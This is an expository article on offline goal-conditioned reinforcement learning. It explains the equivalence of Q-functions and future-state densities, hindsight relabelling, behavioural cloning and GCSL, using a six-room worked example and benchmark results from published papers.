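# Offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning as learning from data rather than reward maximisation

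## The task and two ways of stating it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in steps, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. Usually a designer writes a reward, a number that the agent receives at every step, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a log, a fixed record of past behaviour that contains no rewards, and cannot try out actions of its own. After training, a user can name any situation, and the agent has to bring it about. For example, a robot arm might learn from hours of recordings in which it pushes blocks around aimlessly, and then have to build a tower shown in a picture.

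In *OGBench*, the paper that introduced the field's standard benchmark, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compare the task with the way language models learn from raw text. The text needs no annotation, but a model that has learned to predict the next word can do many other things. Logs without rewards also need no annotation, and an agent that can get from any state to any other must have learned a lot about how its world works.

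There are two ways to state what an offline goal-conditioned agent should learn. In the first, an engineer defines a reward for reaching the goal, and the agent maximises it with standard reinforcement learning methods. In the second, the agent learns from logged data to predict which states each action leads to, or which action came before each state that a trajectory reached. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) places its method in a line of work that treats goal-reaching as "a data-driven problem, rather than as a reward-maximization problem".

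For the natural choice of reward, reward maximisers and predictors estimate the same quantity, as a few lines of algebra show. The methods differ mainly in whether that quantity describes the behaviour in the log or the best behaviour the agent could manage.

### A log of six rooms

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in it. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions in the order they happened. The standard model of such a world, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

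Take a building with six rooms, A to F, and a log of three trajectories.

- Run 1 goes from A to B to C and stays at C.
- Run 2 goes from D to B to E and stays at E.
- Run 3 goes from A to F and stays at F.

The state is the room, and the action is the next move, such as "to B" or "stay". Moves always succeed. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. The rule that produced the log is the behaviour policy, and it may be a mixture of several people's or programs' rules. This log contains one move from A to B, one from A to F, one from B to C and one from B to E. The task is to learn a goal-conditioned policy, which picks an action given both the current state and the state to reach.

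Suppose the agent starts in A and its goal is E. No run in the log goes from A to E, but a reader can work out a route from the three lines, because run 1 shows how to get from A to B and run 2 shows how to get from B to E. Combining parts of different trajectories in this way is called stitching, and only some learning methods can do it.

### Stating the task with a reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definition of the goal-conditioned problem, in which the reward is 1 when the agent is at the goal and 0 otherwise. The log doesn't need to include this reward, because a program can compute it by comparing each state with the goal.

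A plain sum of such rewards grows without limit once the agent settles at its goal, and it barely distinguishes early arrival from late. Reinforcement learning therefore multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its original value. The discounted sum of future rewards is called the return. Returns are easier to read if the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ, here 0.1, for every step that ends in the goal, because an agent that stays at the goal forever then has a return of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.

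Suppose the goal in Run 1 is C and the agent is in A. The first move ends in B and receives no reward. Every later move ends in C, so the discounted total is 0.9. If the goal had been B, the total would have been only 0.1, all from the first move, because the run then leaves B. C scores higher even though it is two steps away and B is one. The arrival reward favours reaching a place and staying there, which is also how Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues describe the objective. Comparing scores between goals therefore means little, but an agent only needs to compare actions for one goal.

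The main tool for those comparisons is the Q-function. Q(s, a, g) is the agent's expected return for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. A critic is a learned version of this function, which scores an action by how well it serves a given goal. With a perfect critic for a good policy, the agent can simply take the available action with the highest score.

Many papers use a different reward. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent −1 for every step until it reaches the goal and 0 after that, so the shortest route has the highest return. Going from A to E by way of B then has a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, and never arriving has a return of −10. If the agent can stay at the goal, a route of d steps has a return of 0.9ᵈ⁻¹ under the arrival reward and −(1 − 0.9ᵈ) / 0.1 under the step penalty. Each return is a shifted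 and rescaled copy of the other, so both rewards rank actions identically. If moves are deterministic, the best achievable return under either reward depends only on the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps from one state to the other.

### Stating the task as prediction

The second statement of the task needs no reward. It starts from a question about the future: if the agent takes this action now, where will it be later? "Later" has to mean something definite, and the usual answer gives nearby moments more weight than distant ones. For a given policy, the future-state density of a state g after taking action a in state s is

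p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ × P(sₖ₊₁ = g), with k running over 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where P(sₖ₊₁ = g) is the probability that the agent is at g after k + 1 steps. With γ = 0.9 the next state has weight 0.1, the one after it 0.09, then 0.081, and the weights add up to 1.

*C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) explains the density by treating the episode as if it had a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each step. The density is then the probability of finding the agent in each state when the episode stops. An agent that leaves A and does exactly what run 1 did will stop in B with probability 0.1 and in C with probability 0.9.

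Their paper recasts goal-reaching as two problems, predicting the future state and then controlling it. An agent can solve the first before it has a reward or a goal. A user then names a state, and the agent picks the action that makes that state most likely.

Papers differ on whether to discount the next state. The formal definition in *C-Learning* gives it a weight of (1 − γ)γ, so the weights add up to γ instead of 1. The recursion that the same paper uses for training gives it a weight of 1 − γ, as the formula above does. The choice scales every value by the same factor, so it doesn't change any decision.

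### Why the two numbers are one

For the arrival reward, the Q-function of a policy is its future-state density. The proof takes four lines. Write the reward for one step as (1 − γ) times the probability that the step ends in g. Then

Q(s, a, g) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ × (1 − γ) × P(sₖ₊₁ = g | sₖ, aₖ) ]

= (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ × E[ P(sₖ₊₁ = g | sₖ, aₖ) ]

= (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ × P(sₖ₊₁ = g)

= p(g | s, a).

The first line defines the return, where E is the average over everything that might happen after the agent takes a in s. The second line holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The third line takes each state the agent may be in after k steps and averages the chances that these states lead to g next. This average is the overall chance of being at g one step later. The fourth line is the definition of the density. In the six rooms, run 1's return for goal C from A and the probability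 of finding the agent in C were both 0.9.

Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, derived the identity for a fixed policy and called the result a value density. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues proved it for a policy that takes the goal as an input, and pointed out that any technique for estimating probabilities can therefore be used to estimate this Q-function. Murphy's overview gives a more general version, in which the Q-function for any reward that depends only on the state is the average of that reward over the future-state density, divided by 1 − γ. The arrival reward is the special case in which only one state gives a reward.

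When the states are rooms, the density is an ordinary probability. But when states vary continuously, as a robot's joint angles do, any randomness in the policy or the world makes the chance of hitting one exact state zero. *C-Learning* concludes that the Q-function for the textbook reward, "1 if the state equals the goal", is then zero everywhere and useless for choosing actions. Practitioners had avoided this by setting a distance threshold by hand, or by relabelling, which means treating a state that a trajectory later reached as if it had been the goal. Relabelling gives Q-functions that are not zero, but Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine show that they cannot be densities. When the episode ends on arrival, such a Q-function lies between 0 and 1, whereas a density can be any positive number. On a line of length one half, a density must exceed 1 somewhere in order to integrate to 1.

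Defining the reward as a density fixes this. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues set the reward to 1 − γ times the probability density of reaching the goal at the next step, and the four lines then hold unchanged. This reward is used only in the analysis, so it need not be computable.

### Two ways to learn the number from a log

Densities have to be estimated from the events in the log. The simplest way is Monte Carlo learning, which fits the critic to the states that came later in the same trajectory. The log contains one example of the action "to B" in room A, in run 1. After that move, the run spent one step in B and the rest in C, so the Monte Carlo estimates are 0.1 for B, 0.9 for C and 0 for E.

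Bootstrapping, also called temporal-difference learning, uses one step of the log at a time and fills in the remainder from the critic's own estimates. It relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) × P(s′ = g) + γ × E[ Q(s′, a′, g) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. The first term is the chance of arriving immediately. The second is the value of wherever the agent lands, discounted by one step. The learning rule takes a logged step, works out the right-hand side using the current critic, and moves the left-hand estimate part of the way towards it. This is the Bellman update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets both methods beside dynamic programming, which solves the same equation exactly but requires the rules of the world in advance.

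With E as the goal in the six rooms, we set every estimate to zero, then repeatedly replace each one with the right-hand side. After one sweep, "to E" in room B is worth 0.1, because that move reaches the goal. In the log, the agent leaves B for C half the time and for E the other half, so after two sweeps "to B" in room A is worth 0.9 × (half of 0.1) = 0.045. This value rises to 0.39 after twenty sweeps and settles at 0.45. Each sweep removes a tenth of the remaining error because the discount factor is 0.9. A factor nearer to 1 makes the process slower.

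Murphy describes the drawbacks of each method. A Monte Carlo estimate uses whole trajectories, whose outcomes vary a great deal when the environment is random, so it needs many of them. Bootstrapping learns from single steps and is often much more efficient, but with neural networks it can diverge, because the network is trained towards a target that depends on its own output. Some methods compromise by using the logged data for several steps and the critic's estimate after that.

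### Average behaviour and best behaviour

The Monte Carlo estimate for going from A to E by way of B was 0, and bootstrapping gave 0.45. A planner would want 0.9, which an agent gets by going from A to B and then always choosing E. Bootstrapping gives 0.9 if it uses the highest-scoring action in the next state instead of averaging over the actions the policy takes there. The equation then describes the best policy instead of the logged one. Murphy calls the averaging calculation policy evaluation and the maximising one policy optimisation. These are the results for goal E, using only actions that occur in the log.

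| Room and action | Monte Carlo | Bootstrapping, average next action | Bootstrapping, best next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, to B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| A, to F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, to B | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| B, to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, to E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Monte Carlo column gives "to B" a value of 0 from room A and 0.9 from room D, although both moves put the agent in the same room. The difference might be due to having so few runs. If a single memoryless policy had chosen between C and E with equal probability in room B, both values would approach 0.45 with more data. But if the log came from two people, one who always walks from A to C and one who always walks from D to E, more of their runs would leave both values unchanged, and 0.45 would be the value of a policy that nobody had followed. Logs assembled from many sources often mix policies in this way.

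In room A the average column is already good enough, because it ranks "to B" above "to F", but this will not always be the case. If F were not a dead end but opened onto a long corridor that always brought the agent to E, eight moves after leaving A, that route would be worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The average column would rank it above going through B, which is worth only 0.45 because the average includes the wrong turnings taken at B in the log. The agent would then take eight moves where two suffice. A second round would correct this by evaluating the improved policy, which does turn towards E at B, and finding that the short route is worth 0.9. But Monte Carlo learning from the log cannot supply that value, because the improved policy did not produce the log. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which estimates the Q-function only for the policy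 that collected the data.

The identity between value and density holds in all these cases because it is true of any policy. But learning to reach goals involves more than fitting a probability distribution to the log. In the six rooms, the values of "to B" in room A under the logged behaviour are 0.1 for goal B, 0.45 for C and 0.45 for E. They add up to 1 because they form a single distribution over futures. The best achievable values for C and E are 0.9 each, which add up to 1.8. Both are true probabilities, but under different policies, one that turns towards C and one that turns towards E. No single distribution contains both, so fitting what followed in the log will not produce them.

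Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, distinguish successor states, which are the discounted future visits of a given policy, from goal-dependent values, which belong to the best policy for each goal. Goal-dependent values are more useful but less well behaved. They prove that successor states are always well defined, whereas goal-dependent values are in general not unique once states are continuous.

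### Where the two statements come from

Both ways of stating the goal-conditioned task date back to about 1993. In *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), Kaelbling observed that existing bootstrapping methods such as Q-learning, which updates its estimates using the best next action, could handle changing goals but ignored the structure that the goals share. Her algorithm, DG-learning, used that structure and beat Q-learning in a moderately large artificial world with random outcomes. In the same year, Peter Dayan published the successor representation, a table of discounted future visits under a fixed policy and the ancestor of the future-state density.

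Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, extended the reward version to function approximation. They trained one function of state and goal that generalises across both, so that experience with one goal informs the values for others. Their training method factored the observed values into one vector for the state and one for the goal. Later critics in the prediction version have a similar form. For example, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues train a critic that is a product of two such vectors.

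*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020), a blog post from Berkeley, makes the plainest case for dropping reward maximisation altogether. It describes two familiar approaches to reinforcement learning, one that adjusts the policy directly to raise the expected reward and one that learns a Q-function by bootstrapping. It then proposes a third, in which the agent searches for good data and a good policy together. This approach replaces the logarithm of the expected reward with a lower bound, E[log R] − KL, where R is the reward of a trajectory drawn from the chosen data and KL measures how far that data departs from what the current policy would produce. If the data stays fixed, maximising the bound over policies is exactly supervised learning, in which the policy learns to predict the logged action from the state.

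The difficulty is then finding good data, and the post observes that goals make this easy. A robot that fails to reach the requested state has still reached some other state. Relabelling the attempt with that state as its goal turns it into a successful demonstration. Imitating these relabelled examples is called goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC). Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta add that repeating the procedure converges, even from scratch and without expert data.

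The argument is weaker when the agent has only a log, for two reasons. First, repeating the procedure means gathering new experience with each improved policy, but an offline learner gets only one round, on data that somebody else chose. Second, the post says that all experience becomes optimal for some task as the number of tasks grows, which is generous for goal-reaching. A run that wanders for fifty steps before entering the next room does reach that room, but an agent that copies it learns to wander.

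*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (October 2026) still divides the field into two routes, cloning with relabelled goals and learning goal-conditioned value functions. It puts methods that estimate future-state density in the second route, alongside methods that bootstrap towards the best policy. This is reasonable as a description of the machinery, since both train a critic, but it groups methods that estimate what the logged behaviour leads to with methods that estimate what the best behaviour could achieve.

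### How the field keeps score

Most recent comparisons between these methods use OGBench, which Park and colleagues built because earlier papers had tested their agents on borrowed or custom tasks, often with a single goal. It contains 8 types of simulated environment, 85 datasets and tuned versions of 6 existing methods. Simulated robots walk through mazes, robot arms move cubes and solve puzzles, and an agent paints with virtual brushes. The longest maze task takes about 3,000 steps even on a route close to the shortest. Each task has five preset pairs of start and goal. The agent attempts each pair several times with slight random variations, and an attempt ends as soon as the agent meets the task's criterion for success. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed, averaged over the five pairs. To leave room for progress, the designers aimed for at least one task of each type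 on which the best existing method scored between 20 and 30. They formally define the problem as reaching the goal in as few steps as possible, but a slow route scores the same as a fast one if the agent finishes before the episode runs out.

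## Turning the log into training examples

The six-room log records rooms and moves but no goals. A learner needs examples that contain all three, so someone has to choose goals for the moves. Almost everyone does this by relabelling, which means using states the agent later reached as the goals.

1. Pick a step of the log at random, which gives a state and the action that the agent took there.
2. Draw a whole number k from a geometric distribution, so that k is 1 with probability 1 − γ, 2 with probability (1 − γ)γ, 3 with probability (1 − γ)γ², and so on.
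3. Find the state that the same trajectory reached k steps later, and use it as the goal.

For the step "A, to B" in run 1, with γ = 0.9, the probability of drawing k = 1 is 0.1, and the goal is then B. Every larger k gives C, because the run stays there, so C is the goal with probability 0.9. These are the same probabilities as in the future-state density, because the chance of drawing k is exactly the weight that the density puts on the kth step. Sampling goals this way therefore samples from the density of the logged behaviour without computing it.

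When k runs past the end of a recording, OGBench's reference code uses the last state, as if the agent had stayed there forever. That is accurate for the six rooms, where the agent did stay, but when a robot's recording stops in mid-stride, its last recorded pose becomes a goal far too often. With γ = 0.99 and a recording of 200 steps, 13% of draws from the first step run past the end, as do 37% of draws from the halfway point.

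### Hindsight experience replay

Relabelling became popular as a way to make reward maximisation work. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained robot arms by trial and error to push, slide, and pick and place objects, with a reward that depended only on success or failure. An untrained agent almost never succeeds, so nearly every attempt earns the same return and the agent cannot tell good moves from bad ones. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

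The algorithm therefore stores each attempt at least twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and again with goals it reached, and recomputes the rewards to match. This is valid because the goal does not affect where a given action sends the puck. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the method: the reward is binary, and a known function maps each state to the one goal it achieves. The learning algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its own policy would not have chosen, because an agent pursuing the substitute goal might have acted differently. Bootstrapping methods such as Q-learning can do this.

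Kurin reports in reading notes on the 2017 paper that the best substitute goals were random later states from the same episode. The agent has to reach these states itself, so they start out easy and become harder as it improves, which Andrychowicz and colleagues describe as an implicit curriculum. An offline learner has no such curriculum because its supply of goals is fixed from the start.

Supervised methods kept the hindsight goal labels but dropped the reward. A hindsight replay example contains a state, an action, a reward, the next state and a goal, and the Bellman update uses all five. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning needs only the state, the action and the goal. Methods that estimate the future-state density don't need the reward either, because they sample future states at geometrically distributed time offsets, which already accounts for discounting.

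*VPFlow* (2026) uses a reward but no bootstrapping. If the relabelled goal lies d steps ahead, the discounted return can be computed directly from d, and the network learns to predict it. This prediction averages only over runs that reached the goal, so it overestimates the value of risky actions when the outcome depends on chance.

### Near goals and far goals

The offset can also be uniform, so that every later state in the trajectory is equally likely to be the goal. Park and colleagues train their cloning baseline this way. If the recording of run 1 stops on arrival in C, "A, to B" gets B as its goal half the time, instead of a tenth of the time with geometric offsets.

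Geometric and uniform goal sampling produce very different training sets from long recordings. For the first step of a 1,000-step recording, with γ = 0.99, half of the geometric goals lie within 69 steps. Fewer than 1% lie more than 500 steps away, compared with half of the uniform goals.

Geometric offsets suit a critic because they let the fitted number be read as a discounted probability. With uniform offsets, the probability of a goal depends on where the recording happened to stop. A cloned policy doesn't estimate this probability, and since users will ask for distant goals, it benefits from training on many of them, which uniform offsets provide. Raising γ also moves geometric goals further out, but Schroecker and Isbell warn that training on goals hundreds of steps ahead makes the updates extremely noisy. In practice they limit the horizon and accept that the density estimate will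 be too low.

### Goals from elsewhere in the log

So far every goal has come from the same trajectory as the action. That is enough for imitation but usually not for a critic.

Suppose an agent in room A has to reach E, and a critic must compare the moves "to B" and "to F". In the training examples, the first move appears only with the goals B and C, and the second only with F. With no examples for E, the scores depend on how the network happens to generalise. Every example is also a success, so the critic never learns that an action can fail to lead to a goal. Drawing some goals at random from the whole log solves both problems. When E is drawn as the goal for "A, to F", bootstrapping lowers the score because F leads nowhere near E. When E is drawn for "A, to B", bootstrapping passes the value learned from run 2 in room B back to A. Contrastive critics, which learn to tell states that followed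 an action from unrelated ones, use the random goals as the unrelated states.

Pure imitation can't learn how to reach goals from examples labelled with random goals. If the goal is unrelated to the action, the best prediction of the action ignores the goal, so the learner copies the behaviour policy. Asked to go from A to E, it would choose B half the time and F half the time, as in the log.

Policies trained to choose actions that a critic scores highly fall between these cases, because most methods also keep them close to the logged actions. The OGBench reference code uses these proportions.

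| What is being trained | Current state | Later state, uniform | Later state, geometric | Random state from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped critics | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Policies, most datasets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policies, maze logs made of short runs | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policies, maze logs of random exploration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses the same 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 mixture for its critic, and explains that the three sources supply immediate rewards, long-horizon returns and broad coverage. Nobody seems to have shown that these proportions are the best. Park and colleagues used them on every dataset and tuned only the step that turns a critic into a policy.

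In the six-room example, if each recording stops on arrival, the log contains eight states, one of which is E. With the critic's mixture, "A, to B" gets E as its goal in 0.3 × 1/8 of its examples, or about 4 in 100, and the whole detour through B depends on those few.

The second row of the table is harder to explain. Policies usually did better when trained only with goals from the same trajectory as the state, even in tasks that require combining several trajectories. Park and colleagues call this surprising and unsatisfying, because any stitching by the policy must then come from the network's ability to generalise.

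### Weighting goals by whether the agent can reach them

Yang and Pajarinen (2025) argue in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* that a random goal is often out of reach, or the logged action is a poor way to get there, and that the part of training that keeps the policy close to the log makes it copy that action anyway. They keep random goals but train more heavily on the reachable ones.

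The random goals aren't labelled as reachable or unreachable, so a classifier is trained to predict which are reachable. Goals from later in the same trajectory are certainly reachable and serve as positive examples. Random goals are a mixture. For example, E is reachable from A even though no run goes from A to E. Positive-unlabelled learning first treats all random goals as negative, then assumes that a fixed share of them, here one half, is positive and subtracts the error that comes from mislabelling that share.

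The classifier's only input is the critic's current score for the state, action and goal. It outputs a probability c between 0 and 1, and the example's weight is eᶜ divided by the average of eᶜ over a sample of goals. Since eᶜ lies between 1 and 2.72, the most promising goal gets less than three times the weight of the least promising. Yang and Pajarinen chose this form so that the agent would still get some training on goals the critic wrongly scores as unreachable. They alternate between updating the classifier and the agent.

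The experiments used simulated robot arms and hands, with logs that mix expert and random trajectories and ten training runs per setting. The results below are for TD3BC, an offline method that maximises the critic's score while staying close to the logged actions. The scores are on the paper's own scale, not OGBench's percentages.

| Task | Half expert data, unweighted | Half expert data, weighted | One-tenth expert data, unweighted | One-tenth expert data, weighted |
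|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 28.2 | 34.2 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Pick and place | 28.2 | 31.6 | 3.6 | 23.8 |
| Rotate a block about one axis | 32.8 | 49.4 | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| Rotate an egg | 34.0 | 48.2 | 7.8 | 20.7 |

Yang and Pajarinen conclude that the weighting helps less as expert data becomes scarcer, which is true of the block task, but on the two arm tasks the benefit grows several times over. The benefit also depends on the base method. With MCQ, another offline algorithm, the pushing score rose only from 37.95 to 38.14. Yang and Pajarinen acknowledge that the weights are only as good as the critic. The tasks are short, single manipulations, so the results are weak evidence of whether the weighting helps an agent combine trajectories.

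### The whole state or part of it

Relabelling also requires a decision about what counts as a goal. *GCHR* (2025) defines the goals available at step t as φ(s) for every state s from t to the end of the trajectory, where φ extracts the part of the state that matters. By default, OGBench uses the whole state as the goal. This requires no knowledge of the task, but the goal then specifies more than the user wants. In the single-cube task, a state consists of 28 numbers, including some for the arm's joints, but success depends only on the cube's position.

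*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) measured how much performance drops when goals include irrelevant coordinates. Its method pairs each goal with a query, a list of ones and zeros that marks which coordinates count. Training uses many random queries, and at test time the user supplies the query for the task. Averaged over five learning methods and five manipulation tasks, whole-state goals scored 24.5, goals with queries 55.0, and goals containing only the task's own coordinates 60.6. In a maze where the state is just the agent's position, the three scores were 47.2, 47.5 and 47.6, as one would expect if irrelevant coordinates caused the gap in the manipulation tasks.

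The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In their experiments on the two-cube task, a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning, a bootstrapping method, scored 2 with whole-state goals, 23 with queries and 44 with the task's coordinates. Park and colleagues had obtained 40 with whole-state goals on the same dataset, so part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. Queries can also lower scores, as in a maze with a four-legged robot, where the same method fell from 61 to 30.

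### How bad labels show up

An agent trained on goals that are too near reaches nearby goals but fails at distant ones. With the reference setting of γ = 0.995, only about one geometric draw in three million lands 3,000 or more steps ahead, the distance OGBench's longest maze task requires. A critic trained only on those draws sees almost no examples at that range. Engineers can catch this before training by comparing the offsets in their examples with the distances that users will ask for.

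Another sign is a critic that gives nearly every goal the worst possible score. One cause is leaving out examples whose goal is the current state. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so these are nearly the only examples without a step penalty. Without them, nearly every target is −1 plus a discounted estimate, and with γ = 0.99 the estimates fall towards −100, the value of never reaching the goal.

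Whole-state goals can produce the same symptom. Vélez García and colleagues trained a network to estimate the number of steps remaining and tracked its estimate through an episode where the robot placed a cube. With whole-state goals, the estimate stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target, because the arm's pose and velocities still didn't match. When they trained with queries and asked only about the cube's position, the estimate fell as the cube approached.

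## Training the policy by imitation

Once relabelling has turned the log into a list of states, actions and goals, the simplest use of the list is goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC), which predicts the action from the other two. Write π(a | s, g) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s when the goal is g. Training minimises the loss

L(π) = −E[ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g) ],

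where E averages over the steps t of the log and over goals g from later in the same trajectory. The algorithm repeats three operations.

1. Draw a batch of relabelled examples from the log.
2. Feed each state and its goal into a neural network, which returns a probability for every action.
3. Adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the logged action.

The loss on an example is 0.11 if the policy gives the logged action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. When the same state and goal appear with different actions, the loss is lowest if the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the log, so if the log has left three times and right once, the best probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If actions are continuous, like motor torques, the policy is usually a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the network's output. If the curve's width is fixed,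 minimising the loss amounts to minimising the squared difference between the predicted and the logged action.

Because the training targets come from the log, GCBC avoids the feedback that can make bootstrapping diverge.

### The clone in the six rooms

If each recording stops on arrival, the six-room log yields seven examples.

| Room | Goal | Logged action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | to B | run 1 |
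| A | C | to B | run 1 |
| B | C | to C | run 1 |
| D | B | to B | run 2 |
| D | E | to B | run 2 |
| B | E | to E | run 2 |
| A | F | to F | run 3 |

In room B with goal E, the only example is a move to E, so a trained clone always makes that move, which is correct. A clone without the goal input would be trained on one move to C and one to E, so it would choose correctly half the time.

The table has no row for room A with goal E, so the loss has no term for that pair. Every answer gives the same loss, and what the network does depends on how the rooms are encoded. If its inputs are coordinates and E lies beside C, it will probably choose "to B", as it does for C. If E lies beside F, it will probably send the agent into the dead end. If it chooses "to B" half the time, the agent reaches E in half its attempts, because the clone makes no mistakes once it is in B.

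Room D with goal C is also missing from the data, but the clone will probably succeed there, because every example from D has the action "to B" and the clone has learned to go from B to C.

### Collecting new data with the clone

An agent that can still act can fill such gaps itself. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, 2019) built a complete learning algorithm on this idea, called goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). The agent starts with random actions, then repeats a loop.

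1. Pick a goal and run the current policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Relabel the run by pairing every state with every later state. A run of 50 steps gives 1,225 examples.
3. Add these examples to those from all earlier runs, and train the policy on the whole collection.

Each example can also include h, the number of steps between the state and the goal, so that the policy learns to be at g in h steps. The objective is the probability of being at the goal when time runs out, regardless of how quickly the agent reaches it. Relabelling suits this objective because if the agent was at g exactly h steps after an action, that action is a reasonable choice for reaching g in h steps, even if a shorter route exists. This is also true of old runs, so the algorithm never has to discard data. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the loop maximises a lower bound on the objective, and the guarantee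 is strongest when the data come from the current policy.

Suppose a user asks the six-room clone to go from A to E. If it moves to B, it then goes on to E, and the run adds the missing example, "A, goal E, to B". If it moves to F, the loop labels the run as a success for goal F, and the clone learns nothing about E. A clone that chose between B and F at random would find B within four attempts with a probability of 15 in 16. But after the first 10,000 steps, the published algorithm always takes the most probable action, so a clone with a slight preference for F may go there every time.

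*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* tests GCSL on five simulated tasks of 50 steps each: moving through four connected rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft, opening a cabinet door and turning a valve with a robotic claw. The paper compares GCSL with two other methods. TD3 with hindsight experience replay is a bootstrapping method that maintains four networks, while GCSL maintains one. PPO learns only from its latest runs and cannot relabel. Measured by final distance to the goal, GCSL matched or beat both methods on four tasks, by a large margin on pushing and the claw, and did slightly worse than PPO on the door. Its results also varied less than TD3's across nine combinations of network size and training frequency.

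Ghosh and colleagues worried that an objective that doesn't favour speed would produce roundabout routes, but in practice the routes were fairly direct. They suspect this is because the policy uses one network for all values of h, which pushes it towards behaviour that is consistent over time.

### Learning from failed attempts

The loop goes wrong in the six rooms because it records a failed trip to E only as a successful trip to F. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2025) scores each run twice, once against the states the agent reached and once against the goal it was pursuing.

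Their network estimates the probability that an action leads close to a goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. When the goal is a state that the run reached, the training target for the logged action is 1, with a weak pull towards 0 on all actions. When it is the run's original goal, the target is a similarity score between that goal and the state where the run ended. A second network learns this score from the runs by distinguishing pairs of states a few steps apart from pairs far apart or in different runs, so it needs no reward or predefined distance measure. In the six rooms, a trip that aimed for E and ended in F would push the estimate for moving from A to F with goal E towards 0, and the estimate for moving to B would soon be higher.

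The experiments support this explanation of the failure. On a plane with an obstacle in the middle, an agent that learned only from the goals it reached got stuck, one that learned only from its original goals improved slowly, and one that used both did best. In another test, each policy was first trained for ten updates to move right. GCSL never overcame this bias, while the new method recovered almost completely. The new method was also the only one of six that reliably learned to push a puck with discrete actions. With continuous actions, a contrastive critic did about as well at pushing, and GCSL learned fastest on a simple reaching task.

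In all of these experiments the agent gathered its own data. The correction also requires a record of which goal the agent was pursuing in each run, which an unlabelled log lacks.

### What is left when the log is fixed

An offline learner can use the same loss and relabelling, and can still learn from any policy's data, but it cannot collect the new runs needed to fill the gap between A and E. Ghosh and colleagues give a guarantee for a fixed log, but it assumes that each action has a deterministic outcome and that the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action in every state.

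Experiments give conflicting evidence on how much the new runs matter. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the agent's own runs with uniformly random ones, learning became much slower, and they judged fresh data to be crucial. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained GCBC on random logs for the same five tasks and compared it with the published GCSL results after equal amounts of data. These are the percentages of goals reached.

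| Task | GCBC on a random log | GCSL with its own runs |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a valve | 14.8 | 28 |
| Opening a door | 95.8 | 28 |
| Four rooms | 63.0 | 81 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 54.7 | 70 |
| Pushing a block | 81.8 | 83 |
| Average | 62.0 | 58 |

GCSL beat the offline clone on four of the five tasks, and the average is higher for the random log only because of the door task. The offline clone also had a larger network, with two layers of 1,024 units against GCSL's layers of 400 and 300, and Ghosh and colleagues had found that GCSL does much better with larger networks. Since the offline clone lost four tasks despite this advantage, the table is better evidence that new data help than that they don't, although Emmons and colleagues conclude that offline training appears to be enough here.

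### Asking for a return instead of a goal

A learner can relabel a trajectory in hindsight with either the state it reached or the reward it earned. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the network a command as input and training it to output the action that fulfilled the command. The command can be a goal state, but it is usually an amount of reward, sometimes with a number of steps to earn it in. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the loss as the squared difference between the logged action and π(s, r), where r is the reward that followed. At test time the user sets r to the maximum.

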